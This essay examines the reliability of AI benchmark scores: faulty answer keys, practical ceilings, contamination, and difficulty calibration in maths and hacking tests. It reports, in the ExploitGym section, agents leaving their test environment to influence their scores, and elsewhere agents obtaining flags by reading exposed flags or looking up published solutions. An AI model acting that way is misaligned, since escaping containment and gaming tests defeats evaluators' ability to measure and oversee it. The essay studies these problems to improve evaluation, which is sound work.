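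Even the difference between 2 and 0 is too small to establish much. If the conjectures were a random sample from a larger pool, it could easily be due to chance. The repeated attempts are better evidence of Astra's ability, because they show that it can solve problems 74 and 126 reliably. They aren't evidence of how often the other models would succeed with more attempts.

### What open problems gain and lose

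A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, provided the problem really is open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. This is less likely to happen with FrontierMath Erdős, because specialists have studied most of its problems closely for decades. Once someone solves one of them, the proof may enter the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping such problems and comparing all the models on the rest.

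The drawback is that the designers don't know how hard the problems are. Problem 548 had been open since 1962, yet Bloom called Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". He considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five. Nobody could have confidently ranked the two problems by difficulty beforehand, and some of the 63 remaining problems may also have easy solutions that everyone has missed.

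Some open problems may have no solution in the required form. Each problem in Epoch AI's earlier set of unsolved problems asks for a specific object, such as a graph or a polynomial. If no such object exists, no model can succeed, and Epoch AI estimates that this is the case for 10% to 40% of the set. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this issue because it also accepts disproofs. The exception would be a conjecture that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

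A model can also find a correct argument and still score zero because it can't write it in Lean. This is most likely when the proof relies on standard results that Lean's library lacks, since the model has to prove those as well. Unlike ExploitBench's ladder, the test gives no credit for partial progress, so the four models that scored zero could differ considerably in ability.

The ten problems in First Proof all have known proofs of limited length. In October they distinguished between five systems, whose scores ranged from 0 to 9. But every problem was solved by at least one system, so the best systems have little room left to improve, and thirty experts will have to meet again to grade the next batch.

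## How many test items are faulty, and what does that do to scores?

When every model fails an item, the item may be hard or faulty. First Proof's October problems are unlikely to be faulty, because at least one system solved each of them. Most benchmarks still contain items that no model has solved, and for some of these the scorer would reject even a perfect solution.

### Five kinds of fault

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) audits Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems collected from contest websites. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, describes faults in CyberGym, where an agent has to trigger a known software flaw. The examples below come from these two audits.

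| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | An Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. |
| Ambiguous or inconsistent statement | A CyberGym description of a flaw doesn't agree with the patch that decides whether an attempt succeeded. |
| Impossible task | An Omni-MATH problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the figure is missing. |
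| Broken environment | Constraints in the software that runs CyberGym make an attempt fail for reasons unrelated to the flaw. |
| Scorer that rejects correct work | A model gives an answer as ⌈n(n+1)/3⌉. The key gives the same quantity as a sum, and the judge doesn't recognise that they are equal. |

All of these can make a capable model fail. Other faulty items give a model credit without requiring any skill. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem at a particular contest. Nobody could work this out without the question papers, yet GPT-5 gave the right answer.

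The practical ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score a perfect solver could get, given its faulty or impossible items. The 40-item hacking test with five broken items had a ceiling of 87.5%, so its score of 60% rose to 69%. The general correction is

corrected score = raw score / practical ceiling

This assumes that the model earned all its points on sound items. It also requires a good estimate of how many items are faulty, which is hard to get.

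### The FrontierMath audit

In 2024, second reviews of FrontierMath found a 5% error rate, which Besiroglu and colleagues considered comparable to that of ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* put the original error rate at 7%. By then, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but assumed 10% to be cautious.

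On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. It released version 2 on 12 June, and the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the corrections and removals.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 |
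|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI found errors in 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Most needed only a repair, but Epoch AI dropped more than a third of the faulty problems in Tier 4, presumably because research problems are harder to fix. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". If the errors would have made a perfect solver fail all 147 problems, it would have scored 58%.

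Before the audit, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3. The highest possible score on those tiers may have been as low as 57%, so the model may have been close to the maximum.

The October 2025 study examined how many problems models could solve at all. GPT-5 solved 29% of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, with smaller gains from each doubling of the number of runs. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and every attempt failed. Across all models and runs, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that more runs would not bring this to 70%. It subtracted its 10% allowance for errors from the remaining 30% and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach.

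The audit undermines that conclusion, because some of the models' apparent limits were due to faulty problems. If 43% of the problems in these tiers were faulty, at most 57% were sound, which is also the share that models had already solved. The match is probably partly a coincidence, since a model can get credit on an ambiguous problem by happening to read it as the author did. But even if unsolved problems were no more likely to be faulty than the rest, about four of the ten that GPT-5 failed 100 times would have had errors.

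### How scores and rankings moved

Epoch AI reports that all scores rose in version 2 and that rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The table compares three older models' Tier 4 scores in the two versions. The version 1 scores come from Epoch AI for GPT-5 Pro and from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* for GPT-5.2. Both models' version 2 scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. Both scores for GPT-5.5 come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard. The middle column divides each version 1 score by 62%, the highest possible score if all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were impossible to solve.

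| Model | Version 1 | Version 1, corrected for the ceiling | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 57% | 72.5% |

The three models stayed in the same order, but GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2 grew from 18 points to about 40. Every model scores zero on impossible items, so including them shrinks the measured gap between stronger and weaker models. The simple correction gives the right new score for GPT-5 Pro but one that is far too low for GPT-5.5.

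Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's rise to the corrected problems, arguing that the old version had been rejecting correct answers. That is barely possible. The model had solved 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and version 2 has 41 private ones. If it had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 that Epoch AI repaired, it would have reached 29 of 41, or 71%. In any less extreme case, chance or different test settings must explain part of the rise, and I see no reason to expect the most extreme case.

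### What expert review missed

An unlucky sample can't plausibly explain the low 2024 estimate. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of only 20 would contain at most one faulty problem about three times in 10,000. Unless the problems added later were much worse, the second reviewers must have missed most of the errors in the problems they checked.

The main reason is probably that the problems are so hard. To check one properly, a reviewer has to solve it, which takes a specialist hours or days. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, told Besiroglu and colleagues that the problems he saw were outside his area and looked like things he had "no idea how to solve". A reviewer with limited time will tend to follow the author's solution instead, and may accept any hidden assumption in it. Riemann-Bench guards against this by having problems re-solved blind, without the author's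 solution, but this covers only 25 problems.

The rule against guessable answers may have led to more faulty items. When the answer is a very large integer, a mistake anywhere in the calculation changes the result, and the wrong integer looks as plausible as the right one.

The errors were also hard to detect while scores were low. In 2024 models solved almost none of the problems, so a model's disagreement with the answer key was no evidence that the key was wrong. By spring 2026 the best models were solving about half. If several models that strong independently reach the same answer and it differs from the key, someone should check the key.

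Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100% on Tier 4, so at least one model has matched every stored answer in the private set. This is good evidence that the remaining answers are right, because a model could match a wrong answer only by repeating the author's mistake. The evidence would be weaker if similar models had suggested the corrections.

### Omni-MATH-2 and the choice of judge

Omni-MATH-2 is the corrected version of Omni-MATH. A mathematician with PhD-level training read all 4,428 problem statements twice, edited 647 of them (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary scoring. Of the tagged problems, 115 require a proof, 61 involve an image, 54 require an estimate and 25 are unusable, for instance because the statement contains the solution. A few have more than one tag. Many of the edits only removed clutter or fixed formatting, so the 14.6% is not an error rate of the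 kind reported for FrontierMath.

The problems that ask for an estimate show that a scorer can be unsuited to an item. In the original contest, a close estimate earned most of the points. GPT-5 gave an estimate that would have earned 18.44 out of 20 there, but the judge marked it wrong because it didn't equal the exact value.

Models don't reliably object to faulty items. On Soohak's Refusal set, every model missed more than half of the faults. Even a correct objection may get no credit. GPT-5 replied that information was missing on 28 of the 61 image problems, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that it was, but one judge marked all 28 replies wrong and the other marked 27 wrong. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* reports that 124 of Soohak's 340 Challenge problems were not solved by any model. The scores alone can't show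 how many of those are faulty.

Ballon and colleagues set the tagged problems aside and had five models answer the other 4,181. Two language models then graded the answers: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, which the creators of Omni-MATH had trained for the purpose. The ranking changed with the judge, and Gemini 3 Pro rose to first place under GPT-5 mini. On the hardest quarter of the problems, switching judges changed one model's score by 12 points and another's by about 4 points in the opposite direction, so no single correction could fix the scores of all the models.

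The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of those not caused by faulty items. Omni-Judge therefore misgraded perhaps 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong. An error rate of even 7% matters when the leading models score around 85%.

The same check turned up 14 faulty items, 11 with wrong or incomplete keys and 3 with badly posed statements. Ballon and colleagues were not auditing the keys, so more errors probably remain. A better judge doesn't solve the problem of faulty items. In the divisibility example, GPT-5 gave a complete and correct answer, but GPT-5 mini rejected it because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but for the wrong reasons.

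### Practical ceilings for hacking tests

Estimates of the highest achievable score depend more on judgement in hacking tests than in mathematics tests. A mathematician can eventually establish the right answer to a faulty problem. A working exploit proves that a hacking item is solvable, but if years of attempts have failed, the item could still be either impossible or just very hard.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and adjusts some of them for their ceilings, the highest scores that can be achieved. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the intended flaw, so it set that benchmark's ceiling at 95%. It suspects the true ceiling is lower because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic reports that leading models cause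 some kind of crash more than 95% of the time, but an agent that crashes the program through a different flaw scores zero, even though it may have followed the instructions as written.

Several companies now claim more than 90% on CyberGym. The company depthfirst argues that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security skills. It doesn't count the faulty items, and it isn't neutral, because it has its own internal test. Still, five points on CyberGym is about 75 items, and Epoch AI thinks roughly that many have loose descriptions.

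The correction is much larger for ExploitGym. Its designers told Epoch AI privately that they think 60% to 70% of its flaws can be exploited when the target's defences are off. Epoch AI uses the midpoint, 65%, which would mean that about 584 of the 898 items are solvable. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 items, which is 17.5% of the total but 26.9% of the estimated solvable items. The table shows how the second percentage changes with the estimate.

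| Model | Share of all 898 items | If 70% are solvable | If 65% are solvable | If 60% are solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | 19.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | 25.0% | 26.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 60.6% | 65.2% | 70.7% |

The ceiling doesn't change the order of the models, but it matters more as scores rise. Uncertainty about how many items are solvable amounts to about 4 points for Mythos Preview and 10 for Astra. Astra's row also relies on the assumption that OpenAI ran the same items with the defences off.

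These figures don't apply to tests with the defences on, because the defences make some flaws impossible to exploit. Correcting scores from those tests would need a separate estimate of how many items remain solvable.

Impossible items are easier to justify in a hacking test than in a mathematics test, because security teams regularly have to decide whether a reported flaw is exploitable, and a correct "no" saves them work. But ExploitGym gives no credit for that answer, so its impossible items lower every score without measuring the ability to recognize that a flaw can't be exploited.

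### The danger of auditing only failures

An auditor with limited time will naturally start with the items that strong models fail, since faults are more common there. This efficiently finds answer keys that reject correct answers, but it misses items that accept wrong answers, because the models have passed those items.

Suppose a model passes 60 items out of 100. Six of those passes are undeserved, perhaps because the model made the same mistake as the item's author or because a flag was readable without an exploit. Of the 40 failures, 8 were correct solutions that the scorer rejected. The model's true score is 60 − 6 + 8 = 62. An auditor who examines only the failures will find the 8 and raise the score from 60, which was 2 points too low, to 68, which is 6 points too high.

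Checking only the items that one model failed also biases comparisons. Corrections restore every point that model wrongly lost, but they restore a rival's wrongly lost points only on items that both models failed.

This matters more when wrong answers can pass easily. On FrontierMath, a wrong key rejects nearly every correct solution and accepts only answers that repeat the author's exact mistake, so even a complete audit should mostly raise scores. Items with short answers, lenient judges or poorly protected flags are more likely to give undeserved credit, so an auditor should also check a random sample of the successes on those items. In the example above, a sample of 20 would contain two undeserved passes on average, enough for the auditor to notice that 68 is too high.

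## Can a model score without using the skill being tested?

A model can pass an item without using the skill the designers wanted to measure, even if the item is sound and the scorer makes no mistakes. It may remember the answer from training or look it up during the test, both of which count as contamination. It may also take a shortcut, reaching the flag or the number by a route the designers didn't intend. Neither can be detected from the score alone, because a flag the model remembered is the same text as one it retrieved with an exploit.

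### How answers reach the model

Many leaks begin when designers publish a benchmark on the web and developers later collect it as training data. Hacking competitions are especially exposed because players often post their solutions afterwards. A model with web access can also find those solutions during a test. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment from CTFusion, a benchmark based on live competitions, in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%. Several of the agent's flags came from public solutions, though ordinary research into tools and techniques may explain some of the rise. CTFusion also reports a score of 14.4% on the reused NYU CTF challenges and 6.3% on live ones. The live challenges may have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

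A developer can raise a score without training the model on any test items, by testing many versions on a public benchmark and keeping the best. Suppose 20 versions are equally skilled, and each has an independent 60% chance of solving any item in a 40-item test. The best of the 20 would, by luck alone, score about 74% on average.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five types based on the remedies that fail to stop it. The examples in the table apply the paper's definitions to hacking and mathematics.

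| Type | How the answer reaches the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself is in the training data, perhaps reworded or translated | A contest problem and its solution are on a web page that the developer collected |
| Derivative | The training data contains the material behind the item | An author bases a secret hacking item on a published vulnerability report |
| Temporal | The item asks for a prediction, but the training data includes the outcome | A test asks whether a flaw will prove exploitable after someone has published an exploit |
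| Distributional | The item is new, but training covered many with the same pattern | A new word problem follows a familiar template |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | An agent comes across a solution left in the test environment |

Derivative contamination is hard to avoid in hacking tests, because the public vulnerability records that CyberGym and ExploitGym draw on can also end up in training data.

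Distributional contamination is the most debatable type, because people also learn by practising on similar problems. Whether it undermines a score depends on what the score is meant to show. A model that has practised thousands of word problems may really be good at word problems, but its score would be poor evidence of general reasoning. Angulo and colleagues accept this and propose deciding in advance on changes that shouldn't matter to someone with the skill, such as new names or an irrelevant extra clause, then reporting how much the score changes.

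### How much do published scores disclose?

Angulo and colleagues also examined what benchmark reports say about contamination. Two outside coders read 41 documents (developers' reports on their own models, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations), of which 38 remained after exclusions. They looked only at the first capability score in each document, so that one well-documented test would not make a long report look better than it was.

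Only 5% of the documents fully addressed direct contamination for that score, and 21% mentioned it at all. Acquired contamination was relevant to the 21 documents in which the model could access anything beyond its own stored knowledge, and one of those fully described a control for it. No document addressed all five types of contamination.

These percentages are rough because the coders often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their median agreement across the eight questions was 0.21. They often disagreed about whether acquired contamination was possible in a given test, and the share that fully addressed it could be anywhere from 0% to 45%, depending on how their disagreements are settled. Evaluators may also have taken precautions without reporting them, but without a statement, readers can't tell a clean score from a contaminated one.

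### GSM1k: a fresh copy of a familiar test

One way to detect contamination is to write a new version of an old test and see whether scores fall. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school word problems from 2021, and called the new version GSM1k.

Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without using language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and Zhang and colleagues dropped any problem for which the answers differed. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen to match the sizes of the answers in GSM8K, because larger numbers are harder for models.

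A fall in scores is evidence of contamination only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so the team compared their difficulty. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, solvers completed an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K came out did about equally well on both.

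The largest drop in any model's score was about 8 percentage points. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them.

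The small drops among the leading models don't show that those models had never seen GSM8K. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the items and solves a share s of the rest by its own ability. Its score is m + (1 − m)s, so memorisation adds

m(1 − s)

A strong model gains little from a leak because it would have solved most of the leaked items anyway. If a fifth of the items are memorised, a model that can solve 50% unaided gains 10 points, but one that can solve 95% gains only 1. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation for Mistral Large, the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, because they think it unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone.

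Memorisation doesn't explain all the drops either. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K, which tends to be higher if the model has trained on that text. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a relatively low probability. The developers of another group of models reported training them on a few GSM8K problems, yet those models showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or chose among versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Keeping the test items out of the training data wouldn't prevent either practice.

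### What each remedy fails to stop

Designers have several defences against contamination, and each leaves some routes open.

| Remedy | What it mainly stops | What can still inflate a score |
|---|---|---|
| Secret items | Training on the items themselves | Public source material, familiar patterns, a developer with privileged access |
| Fresh items | Recall of the old items | Familiar patterns, and leaks of the new items once people use them |
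| Altered items | Reliance on remembered wording or numbers | A remembered method that still works after the change |
| Items that date from after training | Recall of the item, its sources or its outcome | Familiar patterns, web search, an inaccurate training date |
| An isolated test environment, with a review of what the agent did | Most answers found during the test | Anything the model learned in training |

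Test questions are hard to keep secret because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's computers. GSM1k's creators had to do this, and although they believed that developers typically don't train on such data, they set aside a few extra problems that they never sent to anyone. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.

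Altering items takes less work than writing new ones, since a program can generate any number of versions of one problem with different numbers. Zhang and colleagues object that such versions cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. The alteration also has to affect what the model might have memorised. ExploitGym changes its flags, for example, but a model that remembers a published exploit for the same vulnerability can still use it to retrieve the new flag. This is one reason that ExploitGym's judge reads the whole attempt.

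Choosing problems newer than a model's training data is only as reliable as the developer's statement about when training ended. Later rounds of training can add newer material, and outsiders usually can't check. A new problem also gives no protection if its solution is already online and the agent can search for it. Epoch AI still allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems aren't public and it considers looking up mathematical papers legitimate. This is reasonable for a test of research mathematics, where finding the right theorem is part of the work, but only while the problems stay private.

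### Who could see the FrontierMath problems?

OpenAI had access to FrontierMath's problems, which were kept secret from the public. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not disclose that OpenAI had commissioned the work. Under their agreement, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems until later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the statements and solutions, except for a 50-problem held-out set that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would receive only the statements for those 50.

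Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Most believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Critics objected to the secrecy and to OpenAI's advantage over its competitors. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders couldn't verify this, and a developer could keep such a promise and still use the test to choose between experimental models. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the contributors. Epoch AI promised to disclose funding and access from the outset in future.

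OpenAI also ran its own tests of o3. Epoch AI says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it had no part in those tests, which used an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own used 290. It says the two organisations' results may differ because of the different problem sets, or because OpenAI used a better scaffold or more computing time.

The held-out problems allow a partial check. If access inflated the scores of OpenAI's models, those models should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The table gives results on the original benchmark, before Epoch AI corrected it.

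| OpenAI model | Tiers | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, solved in either of two runs | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The GPT-5.2 Pro results come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, for which OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions. Contamination would have the opposite effect. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points worse on the held-out problems, but Epoch AI found that neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference was statistically significant.

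This is fairly good evidence against a large advantage on Tier 4, but weaker evidence against one on Tiers 1 to 3. Those easier tiers have only 53 held-out problems, so a 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −5 to 25 points, which is compatible with anything from no benefit to a substantial one. The held-out problems may also be easier or harder than the rest. Comparing OpenAI's models with other developers' models on both sets would help to check this, because if the held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3 are harder, every developer's models should drop by a similar amount.

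Epoch AI states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, even after the June 2026 correction.

### When an agent exploits a different flaw

ExploitGym's main results count only flags that the agent captured through the vulnerability it was given. Wang and colleagues also report how many flags each model captured by any method.

| Model | Flags captured | Intended vulnerability used | Share |
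|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 8% when all captured flags count, and by 31% when only those captured through the intended vulnerability count. Its score on the whole ExploitGym benchmark is 25% by the first method and 17.5% by the second, so anyone comparing scores from different developers needs to know which method each one used.

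Wang and colleagues read some of the records from the other cases. Usually the agent had noticed a more powerful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the intended flaw couldn't be exploited and searched the program for a new one.

The counts in the third column depend on the agent judges. In the check against human experts, 28 of the 58 attempts had not used the intended flaw, and the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of those 28. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview, and at that error rate, about 5 of the model's 157 successes would be mistakes. With only 28 cases, the estimate is imprecise, and the true error rate could be above 20%. Mythos Preview would then have about 136 successes, still more than GPT-5.5's 120. For the five models that both judges assessed, they agreed on 294 of 313 flags, and people settled the other 19.

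Whether a flag captured through another flaw is a failure of the test or evidence of skill depends on what the score is for. A security team that wants to know whether one reported flaw is dangerous learns nothing from an attack on a different flaw. Someone trying to estimate how much damage a model could do should count that attack, because a real attacker doesn't care which flaw works. Exploiting an unreported flaw may also be harder than the assigned task, since the agent has to find the flaw first.

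But the other flaw may be easy to exploit, or the model may remember it from training, as Wang and colleagues point out about older software. The difference between the number of flags and the number of intended successes therefore reflects easy targets and possibly recall, as well as independent discovery. Wang and colleagues treat this difference as an important sign of capability, but their main measure is the stricter count of intended successes, which makes comparisons between models more controlled. They publish both counts, which is better than publishing only one.

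Manipulating the test is different from finding another flaw in the target. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym left the test environment to try to influence their scores (OpenAI, 2026). Angulo and colleagues explain that accounts differ on whether the agents were looking for the answers or for information about the scorer.

### How agents obtained 1,056 flags

ExploitGym has a judge for every captured flag, but most capture-the-flag benchmarks only check whether the flag is correct. Milner and colleagues ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, then examined the full records of the 1,435 attempts to find out how the agents had obtained their flags. Their software put each agent's actions in order and labelled each by its stage in an attack. It then found where the flag first appeared and looked for a genuine attack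 on the target before that point. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model judged each record separately, and people reviewed all 127 flags that had first appeared in a model's own reasoning.

| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags | Share of 1,056 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out the flag by reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
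| Found the flag exposed, with no attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled the flag or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Other, such as a lucky guess | 3 | 0.3% |

Milner and colleagues class the last three rows, 16.2% of the flags, as unsupported. The most common problem was an exposed flag, which a designer can often fix by changing the challenge. Contamination was much rarer, although the method can detect it only when it leaves a trace. If a model remembers a published exploit and runs it against the target, the flag would be counted in the first row.

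Two of the contaminated runs also involved broken environments. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was supposed to examine, described the challenge as "well-known" and gave the correct flag anyway. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target and found the organisers' published solution, which contained the flag. Neither challenge could be solved as intended in those runs, but an ordinary scorer would have recorded both as successes.

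The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. Cybench was also the hardest of the four benchmarks, with the lowest share of flags recovered, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the successes it counts are genuine.

Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points. It also changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings. This count is probably too strict, because it excludes the 115 flags that agents worked out by reasoning. In a cryptography challenge, for instance, working out the flag may be the skill that the designers wanted to test.

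Some of the 151 exposures are also debatable, because reading the flag from a file may be the intended solution to a very simple challenge. Milner and colleagues concede that even a human reviewer can't always tell whether it is. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the software's verdicts. They agreed with it on 93.5% of the cases it had classed as genuine attacks and 86.7% of the cases where it had found no genuine attack.

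An unsound challenge doesn't necessarily give every model a shortcut. Agents recovered at least one flag on 196 of the challenges. On 40.3% of these, some models carried out an attack while others got the flag without one. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. A designer who tests a challenge with only one agent could miss a shortcut that another agent will find.

Milner and colleagues also tried to detect shortcuts with less work, by searching for keywords in the command that first produced the flag. The search matched 28.2% of the genuine attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported flags, so it was useless for telling them apart. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or reveal a flag that someone left in plain view, and a reviewer has to read the earlier steps to know which.

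## How is difficulty calibrated?

Readers need some idea of how hard a benchmark's items are to interpret a score, since 60% is more impressive on hard items than on easy ones. Benchmark designers can estimate an item's difficulty by asking its author, looking up how fast someone solved it in a competition, paying experts to attempt it while being timed, or checking which models solve it. These four methods often give different results because they measure different things and each has its own bias.

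| Yardstick | What it records | Main biases |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' ratings | How hard the author expects the item to be | The author already knows the solution, and models may struggle with different things from people |
| Fastest competition time | How long the first team took | Understates ordinary effort |
| Timed experts | How long paid professionals took when they succeeded | Leaves out those who failed, and newcomers work more slowly than people who know the system |
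| Models' success rates | How often a chosen group of models solved the item | Depends on the group, and may not match what people find hard |

### Ratings by the authors

AISI sorts its single hacking tasks by the kind of person who could do them. The levels, from lowest to highest, are "technical non-expert" (such as a data analyst who knows little about security), apprentice, practitioner and expert.

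Designers can produce ratings of this sort with little effort, before any model attempts the items. The ratings can also be reasonably accurate. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a private set of single-skill tasks in easy, medium and hard tiers. Over about 18 months, leading models improved steadily on the easy and medium tasks, while their success on the hard ones stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. These results show that the hard tasks were harder for models. The cause of the jump is unclear, because Irregular averaged across whichever models led at the time and scaffolds also improved.

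Irregular's ratings worked much less well on FrontierCyber, probably because its challenges have no planted route whose steps an author could judge.

Even accurate difficulty ratings only rank tasks. A "hard" task might take twice as long as a "medium" one or fifty times as long. To find out how much harder one task is than another, designers usually measure how long each takes people.

### How long does it take a person?

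Cybench reports how long the first team took to solve each of its 40 puzzles in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to about 25 hours. They come from real attempts and took no extra work to collect, but each is the time of the fastest team in a large field.

The fastest team's time can be much shorter than the median. Suppose that 100 teams solve a puzzle, and about two thirds of them take between half and double the median time. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest team will typically take less than a fifth of the median. The gap grows with the number of teams, so two puzzles with the same fastest time may differ in difficulty if one came from a bigger competition. Team members can also work in parallel, which shortens the time further. But if a team leaves a puzzle until late in the contest, the recorded time includes hours spent on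 other puzzles.

Timing experts directly avoids some of these problems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research non-profit, describes how it times experts on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours.

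METR thinks its times probably overstate how long everyday work takes, because the people it hires have never seen the project before. It compares them to new employees or freelancers. An engineer who has maintained the same software for years might need far less time.

Using only successful attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose five experts try a task, three finish in 4, 6 and 9 hours, and two give up. The geometric mean of the successes is 6 hours, though the typical expert evidently needs longer. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* makes the same point with a more extreme case. A task that takes people from 1 to 100 hours could have about the same recorded time as one that takes 1 to 10, because the slow attempts don't end in success. The contributor also found that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of one task and 10 hours for the hard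 version.

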